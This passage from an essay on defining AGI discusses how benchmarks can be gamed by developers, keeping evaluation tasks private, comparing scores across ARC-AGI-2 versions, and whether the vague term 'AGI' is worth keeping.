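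Developers can train systems for a published list of required capacities. This is harmless when the list describes the ability itself, such as writing reliable legal briefs, but when a few tasks stand in for a broad capacity, a system may improve at those tasks and nothing else. Examiners can address this problem by publishing the capacities, pass marks and aggregation rule while keeping the tasks private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

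Private tasks will still leak or become too easy, and scores on their replacements may not be directly comparable with earlier scores. Aguilera Briones notes this problem with ARC-AGI-2 and its predecessor, although the new version had a public justification and a clear version number. A company could exploit such a change by claiming progress that came only from easier questions. Examiners could give both versions to the same people and the same older models to learn how scores on one translate into scores on the other.

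A different objection is that the term AGI was always vague, and useful for that reason. Musser recounts how a small community of researchers united around it when, as Ben Goertzel remembers, anyone who talked about building thinking machines seemed "a nutcase". An exact definition would have divided them for no benefit, since they could work in the same direction for a long time before their different goals mattered.

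A precise definition of AGI matters once systems get close to it. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, AGI has already been achieved, while Hassabis expects it to take another two or three years. Aguilera Briones accepts that the right amount of precision depends on the purpose. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness, and a regulator who wants early precautions may sensibly accept some false alarms. But anyone who announces that AGI has arrived needs a threshold for deciding whether a system qualifies.

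The most radical proposal is to drop the term. Siegler thinks it has become a marketing word, and Goldfeder and colleagues would abandon "general" as a goal. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy. These concepts both describe a thing and praise it. If "general intelligence" is partly a word of praise, people will keep disputing it even when they agree on every test result.

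Dropping the term "AGI" seems to have worked for contracts. A research claim that specified all six items would also lose no information without the term, since "at or above the adult median on ten faculties" is more informative. But executives and journalists will go on using the word whatever researchers decide, and some of them may be right under a definition they haven't given. Asking Huang which tasks Astra must do and whom it must outperform would be more productive than telling him that AGI doesn't exist.
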